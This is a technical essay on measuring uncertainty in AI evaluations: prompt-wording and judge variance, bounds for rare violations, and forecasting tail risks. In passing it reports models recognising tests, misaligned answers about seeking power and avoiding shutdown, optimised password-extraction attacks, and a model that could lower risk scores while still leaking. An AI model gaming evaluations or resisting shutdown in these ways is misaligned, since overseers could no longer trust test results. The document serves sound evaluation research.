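Their method runs every task once and picks 220 tasks at random for a second run. If a model always passes or always fails each task, one run per task gives the exact average, but the tester can't know this without repeating some of them. If the two runs disagree on few of the 220 tasks, that is evidence that repeat runs of the other tasks would also agree, which justifies a narrower interval. The 95% confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen results in 15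 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

For a model that passes half the tasks and whose results match within each of the 220 pairs, one of the formulas from Cheng and colleagues gives the first interval below.

| What the interval is for | Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 4,400 planned results | One run per task plus 220 repeats | ±1.0 points |
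| Average of the 4,400 planned results | 1,100 results chosen at random | ±2.6 points |
| Average over new tasks of the same kind | One run per task | ±3.3 points |

The narrow interval is valid only for the score on these tasks, in these wordings, over these planned runs. It excludes variance between wordings because the test didn't sample wordings. A model could give the same result in all five runs of each task and still score 10 points lower under another template.

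The guarantee depends only on choosing results at random from a fixed table, so a tester could use five wordings in place of the five reruns. If the wordings agree on most tasks, the interval for their average score can be narrow. An interval for the average over all similar wordings must also account for the variance between wordings. If the standard deviation between wordings is 4 points, this contributes a standard error of 4/√5 ≈ 1.8 points, however well the five agree on most tasks.

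### Where the prompts come from

Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low end for a user without that expertise. But a program generated their MMLU templates by varying separators, spaces and punctuation, so the 5% quantile is the score under unfavourable formatting. The score with an inexperienced user's prompts may be quite different. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the set of templates is now the main difficulty.

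The meaning of the quantiles depends on how the prompts were produced. A program that combines features at random makes rare combinations as common as ordinary ones. Lior and colleagues treat all prompts with the same meaning as equally likely, so answer options numbered in Roman numerals count as much as options with letters. Model-written paraphrases represent only what that model tends to write, and filtering them changes the mix. For a test of judge prompts, Maia Polo and colleagues had ChatGPT write 10,000 prompts and kept 100 after deleting those that were too similar, which gives unusual phrasings more weight than they had among the original 10,000. Handwritten prompts, like those of Du and colleagues, depend on what a few researchers think to try.

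User logs come closest to actual use. Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their rank intervals to 140,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people asked their own questions. But users who write differently usually also ask for different things, so a difference in scores between two groups of logged prompts reflects both wording and content. To study wording alone, a tester could take common features from the logs, such as missing punctuation or very short instructions, and apply them to a fixed set of items.

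The weights given to the templates can matter more than the statistical method. Suppose a model's violation rate is 20% on prompts written all in capitals and 2% on others, and that capitals make up 10% of the tester's templates but only 1% of real prompts. The average rate is 3.8% over the templates and 2.2% in real use. The 95% quantile, which describes the bad end of the range, is 20% over the templates and 2% in real use. PromptEval estimates a score for every template, so the tester can correct these figures without calling the model again by weighting each template by how often its style appears in the logs. This correction works only for styles that the tester's templates include.

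## Total evaluation error: adding judges and wording to the interval

All of these methods sample prompts for the model under test but don't account for error in the marking. In a test of refusal or deception, another model usually does the marking, and its instructions could also have been worded differently. An interval for the violation rate should allow for variation across items, wording, judges and reruns together. Messing calls the combined error "total evaluation error", after "total survey error" in survey research, and estimates it from a pilot study.

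### From a pilot study to a standard error

The method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. Suppose several teachers mark a set of essays. Each mark depends on the essay, how strict the teacher is, and whether the teacher likes that particular essay. If every teacher marks every essay (a crossed design), a statistician can separate these influences.

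In a model test, the tester runs every item in every wording several times. A mixed model, a regression with both fixed and random effects, then estimates the variance from each source. For a balanced pilot, the tester can estimate these variances by hand. An invented pilot has 30 items, three wordings and five runs of each combination, and each run scores 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The mean squares measure how much the averages differ, scaled so that they would all be about equal if rerun noise were the only source of variation.

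| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1.25 | (1.25 − 0.20) / (3 × 5) | 0.070 |
| Wordings | 0.50 | (0.50 − 0.20) / (30 × 5) | 0.002 |
| Items combined with wordings | 0.20 | (0.20 − 0.10) / 5 | 0.020 |
| Reruns | 0.10 | none | 0.100 |

Each subtraction removes the variation that the sources further down the table would produce anyway. The wording variance of 0.002 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points.

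The tester can now put these variances into the variance formula for any design. Running 400 items once in a single wording would give a standard error of 5.0 points. Splitting the 400 items among four wordings would reduce it to 3.1 points with the same number of calls, and running every item in all four wordings would reduce it to 2.7 points with four times as many calls.

Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings and five reruns for usable estimates. In his simulations, the wording variance estimated from three wordings was off by less than 4% on average, but a single pilot can be off by much more. The 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate.

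He also took a $16 pilot from the data of a $75 experiment and compared their results. In the experiment, models judged how conservative texts were, either by rating each text or by comparing pairs. The pilot correctly identified the largest sources of variance. Its projected variance was within 6% of the full result for the comparisons but 26% too low for the ratings, and a pilot with fresh data might have done worse.

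### Whether the judges are a sample

A factor is random if the levels in the test stand in for others the tester could have used, and fixed if the tester cares about those particular levels. Messing treats items and wordings as random, because a benchmark could have had other questions or other phrasings. He treats temperature as fixed, because testers choose it and its effects are uneven, so a model's behaviour at 0.7 is a poor guide to its behaviour at 1.2.

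Judges could be treated as either fixed or randomly sampled. The April 2026 version of his paper treats them as fixed, on the grounds that testers pick them from a small set of models and there is no population to sample. The results in the current version count differences between judges as error, as if the panel could have included other judges.

If an organisation always uses the same three judges and sets its pass mark with them, the judges are fixed, and an interval that allows for other judges will be too wide. But if someone reports that a model gives unsafe answers 6% of the time without mentioning the panel, readers will assume that other competent judges would find about the same rate, so the interval should be calculated with the judges treated as a sample.

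### Three judges on the AILuminate safety test

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Messing took 36 of its prompts on hazards such as hate speech and self-harm, and collected answers from four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1). He dropped three refusals, which left 141 answers. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled each answer safe or unsafe, eight times under every combination of five wordings of the judging instruction and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. The judges labelled 94% of the answers safe.

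The experiment varied the wording of the instruction to the judge but kept the tested models' answers the same, so it can't show whether the models' refusals depend on the wording of the hazardous prompts.

With *M* judges, the variance of the average gains three terms:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}\times\text{judge}}}{VM}$$

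In the current version of the paper, the first term, which covers how strict or lenient judges are overall, contributes 43.8% of the variance. The second, which covers disagreement about particular answers, contributes 16.7%. The third, which covers instructions that make one judge stricter and another more lenient, contributes 12.4%. Wording alone contributes less than 0.5%.

These shares appear to describe the average over all three judges and all five wordings, so they understate how much the judge and wording contribute when an evaluation uses only one of each. The next table rescales the shares so that the full design's variance is 100, and splits the last source using the April version's figures.

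| Source | 1 judge, 1 wording, 1 run | 3 judges, 3 wordings, 1 run | 3 judges, 5 wordings, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 131 | 44 | 44 |
| Wording combined with judge | 186 | 21 | 12 |
| Item combined with judge | 50 | 17 | 17 |
| Wording alone | under 3 | under 1 | under 0.5 |
| Items and everything else | 62 | 30 | 27 |
| Total variance | 432 | 112 | 100 |
| Calls per answer | 1 | 9 | 120 |

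The standard error is the square root of the total variance, so using three judges and three wordings cuts it by 49%. Messing reports the same reduction, at nine times the cost. The full design cuts it by only about 3 more percentage points, which also matches his result and suggests that the rescaling is right.

With one judge and one wording, the interaction between the two is the largest source of variance, at 43%. Rewording the prompt shifts different judges in different directions, so the effects largely cancel across the panel, and wording alone has a small share of the variance. The effects don't cancel for a tester who uses a single judge. Messing says prompt engineering is not the bottleneck in this test, which is true once scores are averaged over a panel. The April version also simulates how far a developer could exploit this benchmark by choosing the set-up. The interaction between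 wording and judge is again the largest source, at 46% of the exploitable variance, against 32% for the judges alone.

The naive interval for one judge and one wording would include only the item sources and rerun noise, which account for 112 of the 432 units of variance, so it would be about half as wide as it should be.

The same variances show how best to spend extra calls:

| Design | Calls | Reduction in standard error |
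|---|---|---|
| 423 answers, one judge, one wording | 423 | 9% |
| 141 answers, one judge, three wordings | 423 | 19% |
| 141 answers, three judges, one wording | 423 | 38% |
| 141 answers, every combination of three judges and three wordings | 1,269 | 49% |
| 141 answers divided among the nine combinations | 141 | 36% |

The last row shows the most efficient design. Each answer still gets one call, but the judge and the instruction vary from answer to answer, which achieves nearly three-quarters of the possible gain with no extra calls. A crossed pilot is still needed first to estimate the variances.

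Treating the judges as fixed changes the advice. The April version recommends more items, because doubling them would cut the variance of the full design by 38.7%. If differences between judges count as error, doubling the items would cut the variance by only about 21%, while doubling the judges would cut it by about 37%.

### How firm the judge estimates are

Three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges differ in general. As with three wordings, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. In Messing's simulations, intervals based on so few levels contained the true value 80% to 90% of the time instead of 95%. To correct this, he recommends a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses a Bayesian alternative that carries the uncertainty about each variance through to the final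 result. It found little variance from prompts, but it compared only three prompting strategies, a small sample of those in common use.

The result also depends mainly on a few borderline answers, about 6% of the 141, or eight or nine. The judges agreed on most of the others. The 141 answers come from only 36 hazardous prompts. If a prompt tends to produce borderline answers from all four models, the answers aren't independent, and the true error from items is larger than the estimate.

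Better judges may not reduce the disagreement. On 24 of the answers, the interaction between item and judge accounted for 23.8% of the variance with the original panel and 60.6% with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing concludes that the disagreement is genuine and doesn't come from weak judges. But at the earlier rate, 24 answers would contain only one or two borderline cases, and the share could have risen because other sources of variance shrank.

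The shares also depend on the scale. In the April version, the combination of item and judge accounts for 44% of the variance on the percentage scale and 87% on the log-odds scale. Because 94% of the answers are safe, a small change in percentage points is a large change in log-odds. Testers therefore shouldn't apply these shares to a benchmark with a different violation rate.

### Comparing two models with the same judges

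If a judge is equally strict with every model, its strictness cancels out when a tester compares two models. Judges can differ greatly in strictness. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in MT-Bench scores, in the default set-up, to differences between judges. MT-Bench uses marks from 1 to 10, so two judges can agree about which answers are good and still give very different marks. One judge's absolute score then means little, though a ranking may still be sound.

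A judge's preference for a particular model doesn't cancel. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) therefore analyses differences between models, where Messing analyses the average over items. If judges' preferences for particular models have a variance of *σ*²<sub>pref</sub>, the variance of the difference between two models can't fall below

$$\frac{2\,\sigma^2_{\text{pref}}}{M}$$

however many items the test has. Suppose the preferences have a standard deviation of 3 points and the panel has three judges. The standard error of the difference is then at least √(2 × 9/3) ≈ 2.4 points, and a gap of less than 4.8 points will never be significant. Halving that limit would take 12 judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* calls adding more items to reduce this error "futile".

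### Coverage in Chatbot Arena and three other tests

Messing found that naive 95% intervals covered the target 78% of the time at 2,000 Chatbot Arena matches, and we can use that figure to estimate the error they left out. A nominal 95% interval has 78% coverage if its standard error is about 63% of the true one. For a win rate near 50%, the naive standard error at 2,000 matches is 1.1 points, so the true one is about 1.8 points, and the choice of judge and prompt must contribute about 1.4 points.

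This error is small and would barely show up in a test with 100 matches, where the naive standard error is 5 points and coverage would be 94%. With 10,000 matches, the naive standard error is 0.5 points and coverage would be about 49%. A benchmark with many items therefore needs to measure judge and prompt effects more carefully than a small one does.

The April version checks coverage on three other tests. For each test, Messing computed an interval from each of 45 set-ups and counted how many of the intervals contained the average over the whole experiment (for MMLU, the average for the model in question).

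| Test | Naive intervals | Intervals with all sources |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 93% | 93% |
| AILuminate | 80% | 93% |
| Ideology ratings | 49% | 93% |

The naive figures probably make the method look better than it is. All the set-ups in a test used the same items as the target, so the width that the naive interval allows for a different draw of items could cover errors from wording and judges instead. If the rescaled AILuminate variances are right, naive coverage with new items and new judges would be about 68%.

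### The fifth MMLU prompt

MMLU has an answer key, so the calculation needs no term for judges, and the result depends on which prompt wordings the tester includes. With the four wordings that Messing kept, the prompt terms account for 2.7% of the variance, and including them makes the interval about 1.01 times as wide. Messing excluded a fifth wording because it lacked a format instruction, which led to many cut-off answers. With that wording included, the prompt terms would have accounted for 70% of the variance and made the interval about 1.8 times as wide.

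No statistical procedure can determine which of these two intervals to use. In the April version, Messing capped replies at 16 tokens, which is enough for a single letter but not for an explanation. If the same cap applied in the later analysis, a longer limit might have let many of the cut-off answers finish, and the fifth prompt might then have scored much like the rest.

Whether to include it depends on the use. A firm whose software cuts replies short, and whose staff write prompts without format instructions, would see these failures in practice and should count them. Someone who wants to know how much a model has learned should leave them out. Similar cases will come up in tests of misconduct. A rewording of the insider-trading scenario might drop the sentence saying that management disapproves of insider trading. That changes the task if the test is meant to measure whether the model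 obeys a stated rule, but arguably not if it is meant to measure whether the model obeys the law. Where reasonable testers could disagree about a variant, they can publish the interval with and without it.

### Terminal-Bench, where the tasks themselves were faulty

Messing also reanalyses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Test programs check the results, so again there are no judges. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks alone creates a large error. Suppose two agents pass 65% and 62% of the tasks, each agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and the two agents' results differ on a fifth of the tasks. The standard error of the 3-point gap is then 4.7 points, and rerunning the tasks won't reduce it.

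The computer that runs the test is another source of error. Anthropic ran the benchmark under six limits on computing resources, keeping the Claude model, tasks and surrounding software the same. Success rates rose as the limits loosened, mainly because fewer runs failed for technical reasons. Under the strictest limit, a brief jump in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

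Even an interval that included all of this could be centred on the wrong value. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in the benchmark they examined. Correcting the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.96). The original benchmark therefore ranked agents reliably, but its estimates of how often they succeed were biased. For a violation rate, that bias matters more than a reliable ranking, because people read the rate as an absolute number.

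Judges can share a bias. Messing had the three models classify 50 answers about state institutions by which country each answer favoured, and compared the results with the majority view of nine people. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement only from 76% to 80%.

When judges disagree widely, their average may not be worth reporting. When the judges compared pairs of texts for ideology, Claude Haiku chose the first text 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34%, and Gemini 55% to 71%. The judges tended to pick whichever text came second, even after Messing had balanced the order. He left these data out of his coverage test because the overall average, 34%, was "a numerical average of three incompatible answers". A tester whose judges disagree this much should fix the scoring before calculating an interval.

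MLCommons, which produces AILuminate, funded Messing's work. He has also accepted a post at Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes one of the judges. AILuminate already scores answers with several models, so a finding that favours panels over single judges suits his funder. But he also reports that AILuminate's public leaderboard shows only a grade, with no interval.

### What developers report

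Published results rarely come close to this standard. The April version surveys ten benchmarks and three studies that used models to label text. Four of the benchmarks (AlpacaEval, HELM, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard) report intervals that account for the choice of items, but none accounts for the wording of the tested model's prompt. Messing asks everyone to publish at least the exact prompts, the model version and date, the temperature, the number of reruns and the scoring rules. He asks for the full breakdown of variances only when a test has subjective criteria or its labels will be used in further research.

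Messing quotes OpenAI's warning that the confidence intervals in the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, may be "overly tight". OpenAI computes them by resampling the model's attempts at the same problems, so they cover only that fixed set. If a model always solved the same five of ten problems and never solved the others, the interval would have zero width, even though the standard error for ten new problems of the same kind would be 16 percentage points.

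According to the newsletter post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, when AI developers' charts have error bars, the bars almost always show one standard error either way. Even with a correct standard error, such a bar would contain the true value only 68% of the time. In the earlier example with 400 items, one wording and a wording standard deviation of 4 points, it would contain the average over wordings about 35% of the time.

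More recent cards describe some of this uncertainty. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note on the alignment tests, stating that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI tells readers to weigh the results against the failures that remain, the evidence that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring. It also corrected the card's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the runs had been misconfigured. No interval calculated from those runs would have allowed for that error. The alignment note addresses the right problem, but it gives readers no way to work out how high the failure rate could be when a test has found no failures.

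## Limits for rare and worst-case behaviour

Three models in the insider-trading study had violation rates at or near zero under all 36 rewrites. Suppose one of them never traded on the tip in 10,800 runs, 300 for each rewrite. Its measured rate would be 0%, and the usual formula would give a standard error of zero, so the naive confidence interval would have no width.

Adding the between-wording variance doesn't widen the confidence interval, because all 36 observed rates are zero and so their estimated variance is also zero. Using a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution doesn't help, since the standard error it multiplies is zero, and neither does a bootstrap, which has only zeros to resample. But the true variance could still be large. If the model always broke the rule under 8% of wordings and never under the rest, the standard deviation between wordings would be 27 percentage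 points, and there would be a 5% chance that a random sample of 36 contained none of the wordings that cause violations.

### Two limits from the same zeros

An upper limit comes from asking how high the rate could be before a result of zero became too unlikely. For a 95% limit, the tester finds the rate at which zero violations would occur only 5% of the time. If all 10,800 runs are independent and have the same violation rate *p*, then

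$$(1-p)^{10800} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10800} \approx 0.028\%$$

A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If the wordings are the sampled unit, there are only 36 independent observations. Let *s* be the share of wordings that trigger the behaviour often enough for 300 runs to reveal it. Then

$$(1-s)^{36} = 0.05, \qquad s = 1 - 0.05^{1/36} \approx 8.0\%$$

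The two limits differ by a factor of almost 300, and which one is right depends on how violations are distributed over wordings. The next table covers the case where some wordings trigger the behaviour at a fixed rate and the others never do. The last column is the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would give the same limit on the average rate.

| Violation rate in a triggering wording | Largest share of such wordings | Average rate over all wordings | Effective sample size |
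|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028% | 100% | 0.028% | 10,800 |
| 0.1% | 31% | 0.031% | 9,700 |
| 1% | 8.4% | 0.084% | 3,600 |
| 10% | 8.0% | 0.80% | 370 |
| 100% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 36 |

The last row is the worst case, so its 8% limit on the average is the only one that needs no assumption about how much wordings differ. The first row assumes that they don't differ at all. Broadwater models repeated runs as independent trials and acknowledges that correlation between runs would make the resulting uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

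Even 36 may overstate the number of independent observations, because the variants came in nine sets and those within a set can be similar. For example, the four company names in one set are more like each other than a new name is like a full rewrite. If each set counts as one observation, the limit rises to 28%. Other scenarios have only one observation, for which the same formula gives a limit of 95%, too high to be useful.

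The tester can lower the 8% limit only by testing more wordings. A limit of 1% requires 299 wordings without a violation, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. If the tester had run 10,800 different wordings once each, the runs would have been independent draws, and the limit of 0.028% would hold for the average violation rate over such wordings, however much they differed.

### Forecasting the highest probabilities

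At a violation rate of 0.028%, a billion requests would produce about 280,000 violations. Some failures are too rare for any test to find directly. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a failure that is likely on only one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred.

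In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce a given failure, even if that probability is one in a million. This gives them more information than recording only whether the failure occurred. They then measure how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows, and extrapolate the trend to larger numbers of queries.

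The calculation has four steps. First, convert each query's probability *p* into a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit. Second, take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate the share *S* of all queries that score above each of them. In a test of 1,000 queries, this share is about one in a thousand for the highest score and one in a hundred for the tenth. Third, fit a straight line

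$$\ln S = a\psi + b$$

to the ten points. Finally, extend the line to the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

Suppose the line puts the probability that one query in 100 exceeds at 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the one that one query in 1,000 exceeds at 10<sup>−4</sup>. A straight line in these units means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds:

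| One query in | Probability that it exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The first two rows come from the test. The rest are forecasts, which are sensitive to the slope. The forecast for one query in 100,000 would be 18% if the value for one in 1,000 were ten times higher, and 0.03% if it were ten times lower.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of only three families of distribution, whatever the distribution of the draws themselves. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of *S* falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. They support this choice by analogy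 with the regular fall in a model's error during training, but the analogy is suggestive and not a proof. The method also assumes that the ten highest test scores already lie on the straight part.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The team, mostly from Anthropic, had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of four Claude models, they calculated the probability that it would reply to a query with one particular harmful sentence. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

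The line's forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, averaged 2.4 orders. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the bell curve's in 72%, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance. Forecasts improved with larger tests, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 came within one order of magnitude.

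Across the settings, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, so a typical forecast was better than the average error of 1.7 orders suggests. If that average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders on average. A tester who uses such a forecast as a safety limit should therefore worry mostly about the occasional very large miss. Jones and colleagues don't attach intervals to their forecasts.

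Measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

Another experiment tested wording and context more directly. The team generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. On questions where no system prompt in the test had made that answer more likely than not, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The advantage was modest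 in these cases, which are the ones where a developer would need a forecast.

The method doesn't work for the 36 wordings with no violations, because it converts a probability for each wording into a score, and a count of zero in 300 runs doesn't give a probability that can be converted. The tester would need either the model's token probabilities or a better way of sampling rare answers.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed, because many low probabilities add up.

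### Where the extrapolation breaks

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast's error into parts. One part is noise from having only ten scores. With the usual way of estimating how rare each score is, this noise tends to make forecasts too high, which is consistent with the original experiments, where forecasts also tended to be too high. A second part comes from curvature. If the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low, and more data at ordinary scores may not reveal the bend.

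The third part, a rare kind of prompt that the test misses, always biases the forecast downwards. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case by telling a small model to keep a password secret and sending it prompts designed to extract the password. About 0.32% of the prompts had endings that a search program had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts contains none of these 87% of the time, while a set of 891 contains at least one 94% of the time. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them.

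The failure also occurred on real prompts. The team took toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The test and deployment prompts came from a random, unequal split of the same data, so a difference between the two populations can't explain the error.

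Forecasts get worse when the test prompts come from a different population than the deployment prompts. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of password attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two populations of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes. Suppose one real prompt in a million is written in an unusual style that nearly always makes the model misbehave. If the test source never produces this style, no analysis of the test scores can reveal the problem, yet ten million real prompts would include about ten written that way. Jones and colleagues didn't test any change in the population. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

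Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail follows the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, and a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They caution that a model could lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. An audit of longer replies in the password game found no such leaks, but the largest trained model had only 8 billion parameters.

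### The worst of how many wordings?

Extreme-value reasoning also explains why a worst-prompt result means little on its own. Cao and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower on its worst prompt than on its best, with a worst score of 9.4%, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026). The standard deviation across prompts was 15.6 points, slightly more than for the 7-billion-parameter version, so the larger model in this family was no less sensitive to the prompt.

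As in the formatting experiments, the spread depends on how many wordings the tester tries. For scores that follow a bell curve, it is typically:

| Wordings tried | Spread in standard deviations | Spread if the standard deviation is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 5 points |
| 10 | 3.1 | 12 points |
| 36 | 4.2 | 17 points |
| 100 | 5.0 | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 26 points |

The gap between a model's best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of wordings tested. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15.6 points, the gap would typically be about 45 points over eight or nine wordings and about 78 over a hundred. A model with a gap of 15 points over 10 wordings is therefore probably more sensitive than one with a gap of 20 points over 1,000.

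The reasoning behind conformal prediction gives a simpler rule that does not assume a bell curve. If all the wordings come from the same source and no two have the same true rate, the chance that the worst of *m* new wordings is worse than all of the first *n* is *m*/(*m* + *n*). After 36 wordings, that chance is 1 in 37 for one new wording and 97% for a thousand.

A worst-case score also depends on whether the tester chooses the worst wording once for the whole test or separately for each item. Suppose that, for each question, a model answers correctly under a random five of ten wordings. On a long test it scores about 50% under each wording, so the worst wording is hardly worse than the best. But it scores 0% if the tester chooses the worst wording for each question, and 100% if the tester chooses the best. Real models are less extreme than this. Sadrieh found that a single template was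 rarely the best or worst for all examples, and that the combination of template and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results for individual examples. The worst wording for the whole test is a suitable measure for a firm that uses one template everywhere, but the item-by-item worst better measures the risk from an attacker, who can choose a new wording for every request.

### Rare answers to reworded requests

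In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on the worst wording by measuring very low probabilities of harmful answers. They altered each model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives such answers more often. They then used importance sampling, drawing answers from the unsafe version and weighting each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

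Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the unsafe version once in 10, so each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 runs, the unsafe version gives about 50 harmful answers, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.01%, which matches the original model's true rate. If the tester ran the original model 500 times instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers at all. In practice, the weights vary from answer to answer, which makes the estimate noisier. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

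They then had the model Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target models. For one request, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probabilities of a harmful answer were:

| Model | Original request | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

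All three models would almost certainly refuse in one or two runs of the original wording. A few runs of the worst rewording would probably show the failure, so testing many wordings can find in minutes a failure that a million reruns of one wording might miss.

The lowest figures are less reliable than the highest because importance sampling underestimates the risk when the unsafe version rarely gives the particular harmful answers that the original model would give. For another request, the estimate for Qwen was zero under the original wording and 14% under one of the rewordings. The highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to be too high, but direct sampling of the worst rewordings did find harmful answers sooner. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation (2026)* proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion, which are impractical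 to measure by direct sampling.

The judge's errors matter more as the number of runs grows. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests in one greedy run, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 sampled runs. If a judge wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to fail at least once over 10,000 runs, even if the model never did. A tester should therefore read the flagged answers before reporting a rare failure.

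To predict the worst of *n* new queries, Angell and colleagues use the share of test queries whose risk is no higher than a threshold *τ*:

$$P(\text{at least one of } n \text{ exceeds } \tau) = 1 - \big[P(\text{risk} \le \tau)\big]^n$$

If 2% of wordings exceed the threshold, the chance of getting at least one that does is 18% with 10 wordings and 87% with 100. The predictions were close to the results on the held-out data. But the team appears to have split the 7,725 rewordings at random rather than by request, so most requests would have had rewordings in both parts. The result is therefore better evidence about new wordings of familiar requests than about new requests.

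### A bound on the change between two prompts

All of these methods rely on samples. A mathematical bound on how much a rewording can change the output would be more satisfying. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derive one for the probability of the next token. They represent two prompts by the lists of numbers **h**<sub>0</sub> and **h**<sub>1</sub> that a layer of the model computes from them. If the lists are close together, the change in the log probability of token *y* is approximately the gradient (how steeply the log probability rises in each direction) multiplied by the difference between the lists. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

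$$|\Delta \ln P(y)| \;\lesssim\; \lVert \nabla \ln P(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0) \rVert \times \lVert \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0 \rVert$$

The right side is the length of the gradient multiplied by the distance between the lists. The inequality is approximate, not guaranteed, because the expansion drops a remainder that is small for nearby points and may be large for distant ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so the remainder can't safely be ignored.

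The bound is also loose. If the gradient had a length of 0.1 and the lists were 70 apart, the bound would be 7, which allows the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. A token's probability could then rise from 0.01% to 11%. The first-order change reaches the bound only if the difference between the lists points exactly along the gradient. Two unrelated directions in 3,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the change would typically be about 2% of the bound.

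Another reason the bound is of little practical use as a limit is that the tester has to run both prompts through the model to compute the distance, and could then compare the two probabilities directly. The bound does not cover prompts that nobody has run, or whole replies, in which small changes can build up over many tokens.

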